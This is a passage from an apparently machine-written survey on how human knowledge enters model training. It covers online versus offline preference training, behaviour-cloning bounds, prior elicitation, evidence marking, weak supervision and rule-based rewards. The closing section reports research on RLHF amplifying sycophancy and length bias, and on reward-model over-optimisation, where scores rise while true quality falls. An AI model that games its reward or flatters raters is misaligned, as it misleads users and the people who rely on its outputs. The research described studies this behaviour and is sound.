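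The offline arm ran DPO on the human comparisons. In the online arm, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post and the reward model ranked them. DPO then used the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked summaries as the winner and loser of a comparison.

The theorem predicts that online and offline training will tie, but online training did clearly better. Its win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher when the OpenAI model GPT-4o judged the results on 600 posts, and the gap stayed about the same when the team used only a fraction of the human comparisons. Extra training doesn't explain the result, because the online and offline runs took equal numbers of training steps. Quirks of the judge don't explain it either, because a round of online training also improved the offline policy on the training objective, which the team calculated without GPT-4o.

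In the online arm, the policy wrote new summaries during training, but a model trained on the old human comparisons scored them, and no person judged them. The result therefore shows that a team can get more out of human judgements it already has. It is not evidence for putting people in the loop, although the word "online" might lead readers to think so.

The researchers then went through the explanations that they and others had proposed.

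| Proposed explanation | How the team examined it | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| New outputs are valuable in themselves | Applied the data processing inequality | The scores come from old comparisons, so they contain no new human information |
| Offline training strays too far from the reference model | Used the same penalty in both arms | The gap remained |
| Extra examples make the best policy easier to find, even if they are redundant | Nearly tripled the online training set by adding posts | Almost no improvement |
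| Reward models make better use of varied data | Trained everything on summaries from one policy, with GPT-4o choosing the winners | Online training still improved the offline policy |
| Reward models cope better with unfamiliar outputs | Compared them with policies used as scorers | They did, but they were also better on familiar outputs, which left the cause unexplained |

On the third explanation, machine-scored summaries could have helped without adding information, just as filling in ten more squares makes a sudoku easier even though the printed clues already determine the solution. The team's test suggests that this was at most a small part of the gain.

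### A scorer may be easier to learn than a writer

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging a summary takes a simpler rule than writing one. Researchers call this a generation-verification gap. According to *The Future of Facts* (2026), they use the term for several different things, including that it is easier to pick a name from a list than to recall it, and easier to check a solution than to find one.

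For example, a model learning to score paths through a maze needs only enough examples to work out that reaching the exit without going through a wall beats everything else, while a model learning a policy directly needs evidence about which way to turn in every cell. Choosing the first word of a summary is similarly hard for a language model because the right probability depends on all the ways the summary could continue, whereas a reward model can score the finished text.

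Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn a simple rule than a complicated one, even when they can represent both. On this account, reward-model training first finds a fairly simple scoring rule. Reinforcement learning then has to search only the policies that are best under some simple rule, while direct training searches all policies. The theorem does not account for this because it assumes both searches succeed perfectly.

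If this explanation is right, online training should lose its advantage when scoring a summary is as hard as writing one. The team first tested this by cutting the task to two-word summaries, which leave little to plan. GPT-4o supplied and ranked the training examples, and online training improved the offline policy's win rate by only about 1%. They then replaced the preference for good summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a reference summary. Anyone who knows the reference well enough to calculate this score can copy it out, so scoring is no easier than writing. Online training brought no improvement on this task, even though there was still room for some, since a second pass of offline training raised the score slightly.

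The researchers present their explanation as the one with the least evidence against it, but Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) found evidence against part of it in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They compared two kinds of scorer built from the same language model. An explicit reward model has an extra layer that computes a score from the model's internal representation of the whole text. An implicit one uses the policy's own probabilities, as DPO does, and usually ranks new outputs less accurately. If this were because a policy has to learn to write as well as to judge, implicit reward models should fail on problems whose solutions are hard to find.

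Razin's team proved that an implicit reward model can learn to judge answers correctly while remaining unlikely to write a correct one. It can score every correct answer above every wrong one by a margin d while the total probability of correct answers rises by no more than a factor of exp(d / beta), where beta is the coefficient that scales the reward. If d equals beta, that factor is 2.72. A model with one chance in a billion of writing a correct answer could then learn to judge perfectly and still have fewer than three chances in a billion of writing one.

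In one experiment, reward models judged routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start, which are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward model distinguished correct from incorrect routes 99.3% of the time, slightly better than the explicit one at 98.0%, but it could not produce a single correct route.

Their explanation is that implicit reward models depend too heavily on exact wording. When training makes one phrase more probable, it can make another phrase with the same meaning less probable. In one test, they trained explicit and implicit models to prefer four responses that agreed with a statement over four that disagreed. On paraphrases of those responses, the explicit models were right every time and the implicit ones only about 2% of the time. The weakness is specific to wording, since the implicit models did about as well as the explicit ones,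 or better, when moved from general chat to mathematics or code.

This account may also fit the two cases in which Swamy's online advantage disappeared. In one, the summaries were two words long, which left little room for paraphrase. In the other, the outputs were scored with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap in exact wording. Attention to wording would not hurt in either case, but neither team tested this explanation. In both accounts, a separate reward model can generalise better from the same comparisons, and training on its scores then gives the policy some of that benefit. This shared point matters more than the dispute to someone deciding whether to hire more labellers.

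Swamy's results compare two ways of using one large collection of comparisons, which covered summaries from many policies. They do not establish that any given dataset is enough. The Pong agent that learned only to avoid losing points also had a reward model, but that model was based on early comparisons alone.

### Cloning with less compounding error

The argument for DAgger, in which an expert labels the situations the learner gets into, rests partly on the T²ε bound for behaviour cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that a better analysis removes much of the difference between the two methods. They studied cloning with log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the learner gives to the expert's action. The same loss is used in supervised training of language models. Earlier analyses had counted wrong actions instead.

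Let n be the number of demonstrations, M the number of candidate policies, R the greatest total reward a run can earn, and δ the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. If the expert's behaviour is deterministic, the cloned policy falls short of the expert by at most

8R × ln(2M/δ) / n.

The length of the task does not appear in the bound. With a million candidate policies and δ at 5%, the logarithm is about 17.5, so 1,400 demonstrations guarantee a loss of no more than about a tenth of R, whether a run takes 100 steps or 10,000.

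The reasoning depends on looking at whole runs. If the expert and the cloned policy start from the same place with the same luck, they follow the same path until they first disagree, so the chance that a run contains a disagreement is the same whichever of them is in control. A team can therefore measure that chance on the expert's runs and apply it to the policy's. The policy loses at most R on a run with a disagreement and nothing on the others. Foster's team showed that log-loss training keeps the chance of any disagreement roughly proportional to ln(M)/n, however long the run, which removes the first of the two factors of T in the older limit.

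If every step can earn up to 1 point, R equals T and the limit grows in proportion to the task's length. DAgger's limit is proportional to mu × T, where mu is the reward lost in recovering from one mistake (written as u in the earlier DAgger limit). When mu is about 1, the two methods have similar guarantees. Foster and his co-authors also constructed a task with two situations and two actions in which no method can improve on this rate, even if it queries the expert and recovery loses little reward. Without further assumptions, interaction therefore cannot give a better guarantee for every problem.

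Three assumptions carry the result, and human demonstrators can strain all of them:

- The expert always does the same thing in the same situation. If the expert's choices vary, the guaranteed loss shrinks only with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations. In the worst case, the number needed again grows with the square of the task's length. Interaction does not remove this problem either.
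- One of the candidate policies matches the expert exactly. A driver who reacts to a siren breaks this assumption if the model has only a camera. A small unavoidable mismatch at each step can then build up over a long run.
- The policy uses the same parameters throughout a run, as modern neural networks do. If it needs a separate rule for every step, DAgger can keep its advantage.

The experiments agreed with the theory but made the first two assumptions true by design. The experts were neural networks, and each imitator had the same architecture as its expert. On a simulated walking robot and the Atari game Beamrider, the cloned policy's loss didn't grow with the length of the run. It did grow on a task of closing nested brackets, because longer sequences require a more complicated expert.

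Foster and colleagues still expect interaction to help in practice, depending on the problem. In one example they constructed, the expert's first action follows a very complicated random pattern, but the correction for a poor first action is simple. Cloning needs many demonstrations to learn the pattern, while DAgger can ignore it and learn the correction within a few attempts.

An earlier result gives a less hopeful reason for doubting interaction. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, studied policies that work like lookup tables, with a separate entry for each situation at each step. For any learning method, they proved, there is a task with S situations on which the expected loss after N runs is at least proportional to

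S × T² / N.

When the policy is a lookup table, doubling the length of the task quadruples the number of runs needed to guarantee the same loss. This holds even if the learner can ask the expert for the right action throughout its own runs, and plain cloning already achieves the best possible rate. The table contains nothing about what the expert would do in situations that never came up, and in the worst case a wrong guess ruins the rest of the run. The log-loss guarantee avoids this limit because a rule shared across situations lets the policy apply what it learned in one to another.

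The worst case depends on mistakes being hard to undo, and querying the expert does help lookup-table policies when recovery is easy. Rajaraman's team also found an improvement that needs no extra answers from people. If the learner knows exactly how the world responds to each action, as it would with a perfect simulator, the guaranteed loss falls by a factor of at least the square root of T, which is 10 for a task of 100 steps.

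### Counting labels instead of demonstrations

Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, replied that the comparison between cloning and DAgger depends on what a team counts. Foster's analysis treats a whole run as the unit, so an interactive expert has to label all T steps of the learner's run. Neighbouring steps are often nearly alike, and a person could label just one of them. Li and Zhang's method, STAGGER, works this way:

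1. The current policy runs in the environment, and the method picks one situation at random from the run.
2. The expert gives the right action for that situation.
3. The method updates the policy immediately and starts another run.

Suppose one such query costs C times as much as one labelled step in an ordinary demonstration. After N queries, STAGGER's guaranteed loss is proportional to mu × T / N. The same money would buy C × N labelled steps, or C × N / T full demonstrations, and cloning's guaranteed loss would be proportional to R × T / (C × N). STAGGER therefore has the better guarantee when C is well below R/mu.

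For example, suppose a task has 1,000 steps, each worth up to 1 point, and recovering from a mistake loses 10 points, so R/mu is 100. If each demonstrated step costs 1, a budget of 30,000 buys 30 demonstrations, and cloning's limit is proportional to 1,000/30, or about 33. If a query costs 3, the same budget buys 10,000 queries, and STAGGER's limit is proportional to 10 × 1,000 / 10,000 = 1. If a query costs 100, the budget buys 300 queries and the two limits are equal. If one mistake can lose the entire reward, mu is also 1,000 and the threshold falls to 1. Interaction then has no advantage, since a query costs at least as much as a demonstrated step.

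These are limits on the loss rather than forecasts of it, and Li and Zhang assume that running the policy uses no resources. The 10,000 queries in the example require 10,000 separate runs. That is easy in a simulator, but it could wear out a physical robot long before the labelling became too much work for the expert. Their guarantees also assume that the expert is deterministic and that one of the candidate policies matches it exactly.

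They compared the two methods on four simulated bodies in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with neural networks as experts and runs of 1,000 steps.

| Task | Labels used | Result when a query costs the same as a demonstrated step |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,200 | STAGGER usually needed far fewer labels than cloning |
| Walker2D | 1,200 | The same, with a benefit even if a query cost about 3 times as much |
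| Ant | 400 | Smaller gain |
| Hopper | 400 | Smaller gain |

Ant and Hopper were the easier tasks, and cloning did well on them with few labels. The gain from human-in-the-loop training therefore depends on how much is left to learn after training on the fixed dataset, which a team may not know until it has tried cloning.

Li and Zhang also combined the two methods by training a policy on some demonstrations before the queries began. When a query cost twice as much as a demonstrated step, the combination did better than either method alone on all four tasks, if the team chose a suitable share of demonstrations.

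In one constructed example, an agent walks along a cliff edge, where any wrong step is fatal. Now and then it moves onto a safe slope, where a wrong step leads to a rest area, and it stays there unless it knows how to leave. The expert never enters the rest area, so no demonstration shows the way out, and a cloned policy must learn the right action nearly everywhere on the slope to avoid getting stuck. An agent that relies on queries alone keeps falling off the cliff before it learns much. Demonstrations are an efficient way to teach the walk along the edge, and one query then shows the agent how to leave the rest area. For tasks of this kind, a fixed dataset is nearly enough, but making up for the missing label would take many more demonstrations.

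### How little data a pretrained model needs

The best-known example for supporters of fixed datasets is LIMA ("Less Is More for Alignment"), a language model that Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2023. They trained it from the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA model, using only 1,000 prompts with carefully chosen responses. According to *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape LLM Alignment Quality* (2025), 750 of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit writing forum, and Zhou's team wrote the other 250. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) contrasts this with collections of a million examples and gives the team's hypothesis that nearly all of a language model's knowledge comes from pretraining and a small set of examples is enough to bring it out.

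If this view is right, the pretrained model is such a good prior that it needs only a little more evidence, and people have little to add after pretraining, whether they label a fixed dataset or give feedback during training.

Later work has supported careful selection. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) describes a recurring finding that small, carefully chosen datasets can match or beat large, weakly filtered ones. In several studies, training improved when automatic filters discarded a large share of the examples. These studies compared good labels with mediocre ones, so they don't show how either would compare with having people spend the same hours judging the model's outputs.

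"Knowledge" and "bring out" are vague terms, and researchers have disagreed about whether the evidence supports the hypothesis. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced them with a measurable quantity, the length of the shortest computer program that gets a given model to a given score. The program can contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the model's parameters. Nobody can calculate the true minimum, so the researchers looked for short programs that worked, and their figures are upper limits on that minimum.

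Some of those programs were very small. The three pretrained models tested on school mathematics problems started with accuracies between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the accuracy of the largest, Olmo3 32B, to 72.2%. A similar amount of information raised a smaller model's score for translating English into French from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a 100-point scale of similarity to reference translations. By comparison, the 64,832 comparisons in the Reddit project could carry at most about 8 kilobytes.

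The study also supports the hypothesis's critics, who had found that performance keeps rising as a model trains on more examples, so a small set does not teach a model everything it can learn from training. Olmo3 32B reached at most 78.4% with a program of up to 151 kilobytes, and much larger programs barely improved on that. SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, reached at most 58.4% when the researchers adapted its pretrained version, and needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes to do so. The version that had received its developers' full later training reached 82.8%. Part of that difference may come from the developers' training data, which included practice problems for the same test.

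A short program can also take a lot of human work to produce. Vergara-Browne and colleagues counted the length of the finished program but not the search that produced it. Their shortest programs consisted mainly of a prompt with a few examples. To make them, they drew the examples from a much larger dataset, tried many settings and kept those that scored best on problems with known answers. A team that wants to train on a few hundred bytes of examples still needs a way to find out which examples work.

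## The view that people should state what they know directly

Suppose that in one hospital's photographs, every lesion with a plaster beside it happens to be benign. A model trained on the labels may learn that a plaster means "benign", and more labels from the same collection won't correct it because they all fit that rule. Having a dermatologist approve or reject the model's outputs doesn't help either. The model is right when it classifies these lesions as benign, so the dermatologist approves, which reinforces the wrong rule. The dermatologist knows that a plaster is not evidence about cancer and could have said so in one sentence.

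Labels and approvals each judge a single case, whereas a general statement can apply to thousands. Researchers who favour such statements have people describe the results they expect, mark irrelevant evidence, write labelling rules, or give principles and criticism in ordinary language. A team can do any of this before or during training, so the approach is compatible with both supervised labelling and human-in-the-loop training.

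### Turning an expert's beliefs into a prior

Prior elicitation means questioning an expert and converting the answers into a prior. It is the only method here that turns people's knowledge into a prior in the strict Bayesian sense.

Suppose a clinic wants to know how often a treatment works. An experienced doctor answers, "about 80%, and I'm as sure as if I had seen ten cases." Ten cases at 80% are 8 successes and 2 failures, so the clinic writes the belief as Beta(8,2), which has a mean of 0.80. It then treats 20 patients, and 10 of them recover:

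Beta(8 + 10, 2 + 10) = Beta(18,12).

The new mean is 18/30, or 0.60. It is closer to the 50% the clinic observed than to the doctor's 80% because the clinic saw 20 patients, while the doctor's one sentence counted for as much as 10.

The second half of that sentence matters as much as the first, because "about 80%" alone fits Beta(4,1), Beta(8,2) and Beta(80,20) equally well, and data from the same 20 patients would move their means to 0.56, 0.60 and 0.75. In *elicito*, a paper on a software package for prior elicitation, Bockting and Bürkner (2025) warn that an expert's answers typically fit many different priors. They recommend repeating the fitting from different starting points and going through the resulting priors with the expert. If some look implausible, the team needs to ask more questions.

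Most model parameters are harder to picture than a recovery rate. In their review *Prior knowledge elicitation*, Mikkola, Martin and colleagues (2021) give neural networks as the extreme case, with thousands of parameters that mean nothing individually. The alternative is to ask what the expert expects to observe and work backwards from the answer. Under Beta(8,2), for example, the chance that the next five patients all recover is about 40%. A doctor can judge whether that is too high without knowing what a Beta distribution is.

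Hartmann, Agiashvili and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible Prior Elicitation via the Prior Predictive Distribution*, turned this idea into a general procedure:

1. The analyst chooses a model and a family of possible priors.
2. The analyst divides the possible outcomes into ranges, and the expert gives a probability for each range.
3. A program calculates the probabilities that a candidate prior would predict for the same ranges.
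4. The program adjusts the prior until its predictions fit the expert's answers as closely as possible, allowing for some imprecision in the answers.
5. The analyst checks the remaining mismatch. A large one suggests that the model can't express what the expert believes.

The researchers tested the method on five doctoral students in computer science, using a model of how boys grow. The students gave probabilities for heights at birth, 2.5, 10 and 17.5 years, and the researchers compared this with asking about the model's parameters directly. The paper prints one student's results beside values fitted to real measurements. For adult height, the fitted value was 174.6 cm, the student's predictions gave 174.5 and the direct answer was 176.2. The difference was much larger for a less familiar height parameter, where the fitted value was 162.9, the predictions gave 162.8 and the direct answer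 was 129.1. But on one growth-rate parameter, the direct answer was exactly right and the predictions were far off. All five students felt more comfortable giving predictions.

A larger study supports the same conclusion. *PriorWeaver* (Xiao, Oulasvirta and colleagues, 2025) lets people build an invented dataset, for instance by drawing a student who attends every class and scores 90 in the exam. The program fits the statistical model to many random samples of these cases, and the spread of the results becomes the prior. Seventeen people who knew some statistics but had never done a Bayesian analysis tried this tool and a standard one that asks about parameters. With the standard tool, 15 of them struggled to express what they knew, and 10 mostly guessed and adjusted. Participants rated the priors from PriorWeaver as closer to their beliefs. The study didn't test whether those beliefs were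 true.

Bockting and Bürkner point out that experts find outcomes easy to judge, but that their predictions of outcomes often provide little information about individual parameters. The problem is worse for larger models. In *Expert-elicitation method for non-parametric joint priors using normalizing flows*, Bockting, Radev and Bürkner (2024) let the prior take almost any shape, but the expert must then supply more information, such as how the parameters depend on one another. They tested the method only in simulations. Mikkola and colleagues rule out extending one classic method to hundreds of input variables because it would need too many questions. They also acknowledge that few people who build Bayesian models use prior elicitation at all, partly because the tools don't fit into the software those people already use.

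### Marking which evidence should count

Nobody can state a useful prior over the millions of parameters in an image classifier, but a dermatologist can draw a line around a plaster. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) showed how to train on such marks. Their method minimises

label error + λ × sum of (mark × sensitivity)² + a small penalty on large parameters.

The mark is 1 for each part of the input that the person has ruled out and 0 for everything else. The sensitivity is a gradient, which measures how much the model's prediction would change if that part of the input changed slightly. λ sets how heavily training penalises the model for relying on ruled-out evidence.

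Suppose a model scores how benign a lesion looks by adding a × (smooth outline) and b × (plaster). In the training photographs, benign lesions always have both features and malignant ones have neither. Weights of 1 and 1, 2 and 0, or 0 and 2 all give benign lesions a score of 2, so the labels can't determine which weights to use. An ordinary penalty on large weights favours 1 and 1. But if someone marks the plaster as irrelevant, training can also penalise the score's sensitivity to it, which is b. With a penalty of λb² and λ set to 1, the three options incur penalties of 1, 0 and 4. If this penalty outweighs the ordinary one, training moves towards 2 and 0, so the mark supplies an inductive bias that the labels don't.

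The researchers tested the method on images of handwritten digits, each with a grey square in one corner. In the training images the square's shade depended on the digit, while in the test images it was random. An unguided network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. When the squares were marked, the network's test accuracy matched the 96% it reached on ordinary digits.

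Marks can also reduce the number of labels a network needs. On small artificial images with two valid rules, the network needed almost 10,000 labelled examples to reach 95% accuracy without marks. When the researchers ruled out everything except the corner pixels, it needed fewer than 100. But the saving depends on what the person marks. Ruling out the corners forced the network to learn the other rule, which seemed to be harder, and made it less accurate until it had enough examples. In both tests, the researchers knew which evidence mattered because they had designed the images.

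Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, put marking into a loop:

1. The model picks an example, predicts its label and shows which parts of the input influenced the prediction.
2. If the label is wrong, the person corrects it. If the label is right but the highlighted evidence is irrelevant, the person marks that evidence.
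3. The system turns the marks into a penalty like the one above, or makes copies of the example with the irrelevant parts scrambled and the label unchanged.
4. The model trains on the result, and the cycle starts again.

Their main test used images of sugar beet leaves, some infected with a fungus. The model identified the infected ones with 99% accuracy, which the team found suspicious. Heat maps of its evidence showed that it recognised infected samples largely by the nutrient gel under the leaf, which reflected light differently in infected and healthy samples. A plant physiologist decided that the background was never a valid reason for a classification, and the team retrained the model with the whole background ruled out.

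Accuracy on the ordinary test fell to 95%, but that test still rewarded a model for using the gel. When the team replaced the background with the average colour of the full images, the original model scored 50%, no better than guessing, and the corrected one scored 82%. The researchers simulated the interaction by applying the physiologist's single decision to every image. The result is good evidence that one general statement can be powerful, but it doesn't show that repeated rounds of marking add more.

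The approach works on text too. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, a 2024 paper, describes classifiers trained on both labels and the words people picked out to justify those labels.

Later researchers found faults in the penalty. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) notes that the two parts of the objective can pull the model's parameters in opposite directions, resulting in a poor compromise. In *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) focus on the measure of sensitivity, the gradient, which a tiny change to an image can alter drastically. A model may therefore seem to ignore a plaster in the training photographs and still react to a slightly different one. Their method varies the marked area and penalises the highest sensitivity found there. They tested it on real photographs of skin lesions, reporting both average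 accuracy and accuracy on the group of images that each model handled worst.

| Training on skin lesions | Worst group | Average across groups |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 52% | 82% |
| Labels and the 2017 penalty | 63% | 73% |
| Labels and the new penalty (best of three versions) | 78% | 87% |

The 2017 penalty improved results for the worst group but lowered the average, while the new one improved both. Ghitu and colleagues also report that marking a fifth of the training examples can be enough, and that the accuracy of the marks matters more than their number.

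A better-looking explanation doesn't guarantee better behaviour. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) pasted pictures of clothes onto photographic backgrounds and added misleading clues: a coloured square, a matching background or a tint over the whole image. They then compared different ways of using the same outlines of the clothes in training. Penalties on the model's explanations made its heat maps concentrate on the clothes by up to 14 percentage points more on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points once the clues stopped working. Training the model on copies with everything but the clothes removed raised it by up to 4.8 points, so a team that only looked at heat maps would have chosen the less effective method.

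Removing the background couldn't eliminate the tint, because the tint also coloured the clothes. Dembinsky and colleagues used simple gradients and didn't test the stronger penalty from the skin-lesion study, so the two results are compatible.

### Writing rules that label the data

Experts can also write rules and let a program apply them, a method known as weak supervision. It has four steps:

1. The expert writes several rough rules, each of which labels an example or leaves it blank.
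2. A program applies every rule to a large unlabelled collection.
3. A statistical model estimates how reliable each rule is from how often the rules agree, and combines their answers into a probability for each label.
4. An ordinary supervised model trains on these probable labels.

The third step looks impossible without correct answers to check against, but three rules are enough. Suppose a hospital wants to find reports of pneumonia. Rule A looks for the word "consolidation", rule B for a prescription of antibiotics and rule C for a fever. Their true accuracies, which nobody knows yet, are 90%, 80% and 60%. Call the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones a rule's edge, so the edges are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. If the rules make their mistakes independently, then for any two of them the share of agreements minus the share of disagreements equals the product of their edges:

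A and B: 0.48; A and C: 0.16; B and C: 0.12.

The hospital can count these without knowing any correct labels. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives the square of A's edge, 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64. The edge is therefore 0.8, so A is 90% accurate. The same calculation gives the accuracy of B and C.

Suppose A labels a report positive while B and C label it negative. If the prior odds are even, the combined odds of pneumonia are 9 × 1/4 × 2/3 = 1.5, a probability of 60%. A simple majority vote would label the report negative.

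The calculation fails if rules tend to make the same mistakes. If B and C are often wrong about the same patients, they agree more often than their accuracy justifies, so the formula overestimates their accuracy and underestimates A's.

The best-known system of this kind is Snorkel, which Alexander Ratner and colleagues introduced in 2017. In their user study, subject-matter experts built models 2.8 times as fast as with hand labelling, and predictive performance was on average 45.5% better than with seven hours of hand labelling. Rules are also easy to revise. If the hospital changes its definition of pneumonia, the expert can edit one rule and relabel a million reports overnight, whereas hand labellers would have to start again. But those million labels contain no more human knowledge than the rules. Anything else the final model learns, such as other phrases that often appear in positive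 reports, comes from the reports.

### Principles, rubrics and criticism in words

Language models can follow rules written in ordinary prose, so people no longer have to turn their knowledge into code or outlines. Usually, people write a list of principles or a rubric, a language model scores new outputs against it, and training favours the outputs that score well. The human knowledge is in the list, not in the model's scores. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, also has the model criticise and rewrite its own answers according to the principles.

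In 2024, Tong Mu and colleagues at OpenAI published Rule Based Rewards, a method that allows a fairly direct comparison between stating rules and giving verdicts. The team wrote short rules about when and how a model should refuse a request, such as a rule that refusals shouldn't be judgemental. A language model checked each answer against the rules, and the result became part of the reward. The trained model scored 97.1 on a combined measure of refusing unsafe requests and answering safe ones, compared with 91.7 for a model trained on human feedback. The method suits safety policy well because a company has usually written down what it wants before training starts.

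Rubrics for open-ended work have a more mixed record. In the legal study by Yang and colleagues, they did worse than lawyers' quick choices, though perhaps largely because of length. They do seem to help as a training signal. In 2025 Anisha Gunjal and colleagues trained models on rubric scores and reported relative gains of up to about 30% over training on a model's overall ratings. They measured these gains on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations that grades answers with rubrics doctors wrote, so the test favoured a model trained this way. Language models also wrote most of the training rubrics, using reference answers as a guide, so the gain is weak evidence of how well experts can state their own standards.

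Spoken or written criticism, like the comments on summaries in the 2022 study, is the most natural way to pass on knowledge, but its value depends on whether the model can use it. Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, start from the observation that language models often fail to learn from corrections during a conversation. They trained models on this skill:

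1. A "student" model receives a hard mathematics problem and tries to solve it.
2. A "teacher" model, which has the correct answer or can test the student's attempt, responds with guidance in words.
3. The two continue until the student succeeds or runs out of turns.
4. Training rewards the student for conversations that end in a correct solution.

The team used 2,000 competition problems for training and 500 others for testing. Reinforcement learning on new conversations worked much better than supervised training on a fixed set of successful ones. Students trained on mathematics also became better at using feedback on programming problems, and they made fewer premature attempts when a task was missing information.

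To encourage questions, the researchers added a preliminary stage in which they replaced some of the student's wrong answers with useful questions. They did this more often early in the conversation. Students who went through this stage asked for missing information more often.

The teacher in this experiment was a model, so no person's knowledge entered the training beyond what the problems and answers already contained. The student became better at taking in such knowledge later. Cook and colleagues did not measure how well human experts would teach, and an expert who is still working on a problem doesn't have the answer yet.

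### Knowledge that people can't state or state wrongly

Much skill is tacit, such as the ability to judge a backflip, and a rubric contains only what its author managed to put into words. Schramowski and colleagues concede that even scientific experts don't always know the reasons behind a correct prediction. Some infected leaves in their images looked healthy, so no biologist could have marked signs of disease on them. The physiologist could only rule out the background and leave the model to find the evidence in the leaf.

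That example suggests a partial answer. People often find it easier to say what is irrelevant than to explain what matters, and for a method that only rules out evidence, they only have to say what is irrelevant.

Stated rules also have exceptions. A rule that labels every report containing "pneumonia" as positive mislabels "no sign of pneumonia". A mark is even cruder, since it can only rule evidence in or out. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez describe a model for pneumonia patients that had learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of readmission to hospital. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the asthmatic patients in the data had received better care. Ruling out asthma would have stopped the model from learning this false association, but it would also have hidden a real danger. A doctor needs to be able to state the direction of an effect as well as its relevance. Because people's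 marks can be imprecise, the 2017 method discourages the use of marked evidence instead of deleting it, so the labels can still outweigh a bad mark.

Experts can also be overconfident. If the doctor in the earlier example had claimed the certainty of a hundred cases instead of ten, the prior would have been Beta(80,20), and the clinic would have needed 200 patients instead of 20, with a 50% recovery rate, to bring the mean down to 0.60. Mikkola and colleagues warn that most people can't express their knowledge as probabilities but will still produce numbers if asked. As one safeguard, they mention including questions whose answers the analyst already knows. If only half of an expert's "90% certain" answers are right, their opinion should count for fewer cases than they claim. Labels and comparisons can also be wrong, but a mistaken rule affects every example it covers rather than the single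 example affected by a mistaken label.

Defenders of direct statement reply that people can revise their rules. Seeing what a rule leads to helps them notice what they left out, and may even change their standards. Before seeing the heat maps, the physiologist probably wouldn't have thought to tell the model to ignore the gel. In the PriorWeaver study, participants saw the exam scores that their stated beliefs implied and noticed that some were above 100. One participant found the predicted average too low and added some hardworking students who rarely attended class but scored well.

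Such revisions are legitimate in Bayesian terms as long as people base them on predictions from their own beliefs and not on the real data. Suppose the doctor sees that 10 of the 20 patients recovered and lowers the estimate from 80% to 60%, and the clinic then updates on the same 20 patients. The clinic has counted the patients twice, so it gets Beta(6 + 10, 4 + 10), with a mean of 0.53 instead of the 0.60 it would have got from the original estimate.

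People can also notice a fault without being able to fix it. Participants who used the parameter-based tool noticed impossible exam scores too, but most couldn't tell which number to change, and small adjustments sometimes shifted the predictions in ways they hadn't intended. With PriorWeaver, they could remove the unrealistic students or add more plausible ones. Xiao and colleagues conclude that feedback should take the same form as the person's input, so that the person can correct an error in the terms they used to make it.

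## The view that human approval is an unreliable teacher

When an expert writes down a wrong rule, a colleague can find it and change it. Mistakes people make in approving or rejecting a model's outputs are harder to find, because they may show up only as a slight bias across thousands of choices. Critics of training on approval argue that people tend to approve of outputs that please or persuade them. Such outputs are often also true and useful, but the critics say that training steers a model towards the ones that aren't.

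### How a slight preference becomes a rule

Suppose labellers compare pairs of equally good answers, one short and one long, and pick the long one 55% of the time because length looks like effort. The bias grows in three steps:

1. The labellers lean the same way. Careless clicks would cancel out over many comparisons, but a shared lean doesn't.
2. The reward model learns the lean. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 55% chance corresponds to a score lead of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2, for the long answer.
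3. Reinforcement learning multiplies the odds of a long answer by exp(0.2/beta). At the Reddit project's beta of 0.05, that is a factor of about 55. If the reference model wrote long answers half the time, the ideal policy writes them 98% of the time.

Supervised training on the answers these labellers preferred would produce long answers about 55% of the time, so it would copy the bias without enlarging it. RLHF with a beta of 1 would do the same, but with a beta of 0.05 it would turn this slight preference into long answers almost every time. If the extra words are padding, readers would be worse off even as the average score rises.

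Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved that ideal RLHF makes a trait more common exactly when the reference model's outputs with that trait have a higher average value of exp(reward/beta) than its outputs without it. The exponential gives most weight to the highest scores, so a few very high-scoring outputs can make a trait more common even if outputs with the trait score lower on average.

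### When the score rises and quality falls

Even perfect labellers would not make a reward model perfect, because it has to generalise from a limited number of their choices. If a team trains a policy on the reward model's scores for too long, the result is over-optimisation, where the scores keep rising while the quality of the outputs starts to fall.

Tracking true quality with human judges would be very expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They optimised policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model. As optimisation continued, the gold score rose and then fell.

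One of their tests used best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The gold score followed the curve

gain = d × (a − b × d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b depend on the reward model. With a at 1 and b at 0.2, for example, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which means picking the best of about 1,400 answers. By the time d reaches 4, the gain has dropped to 0.8.

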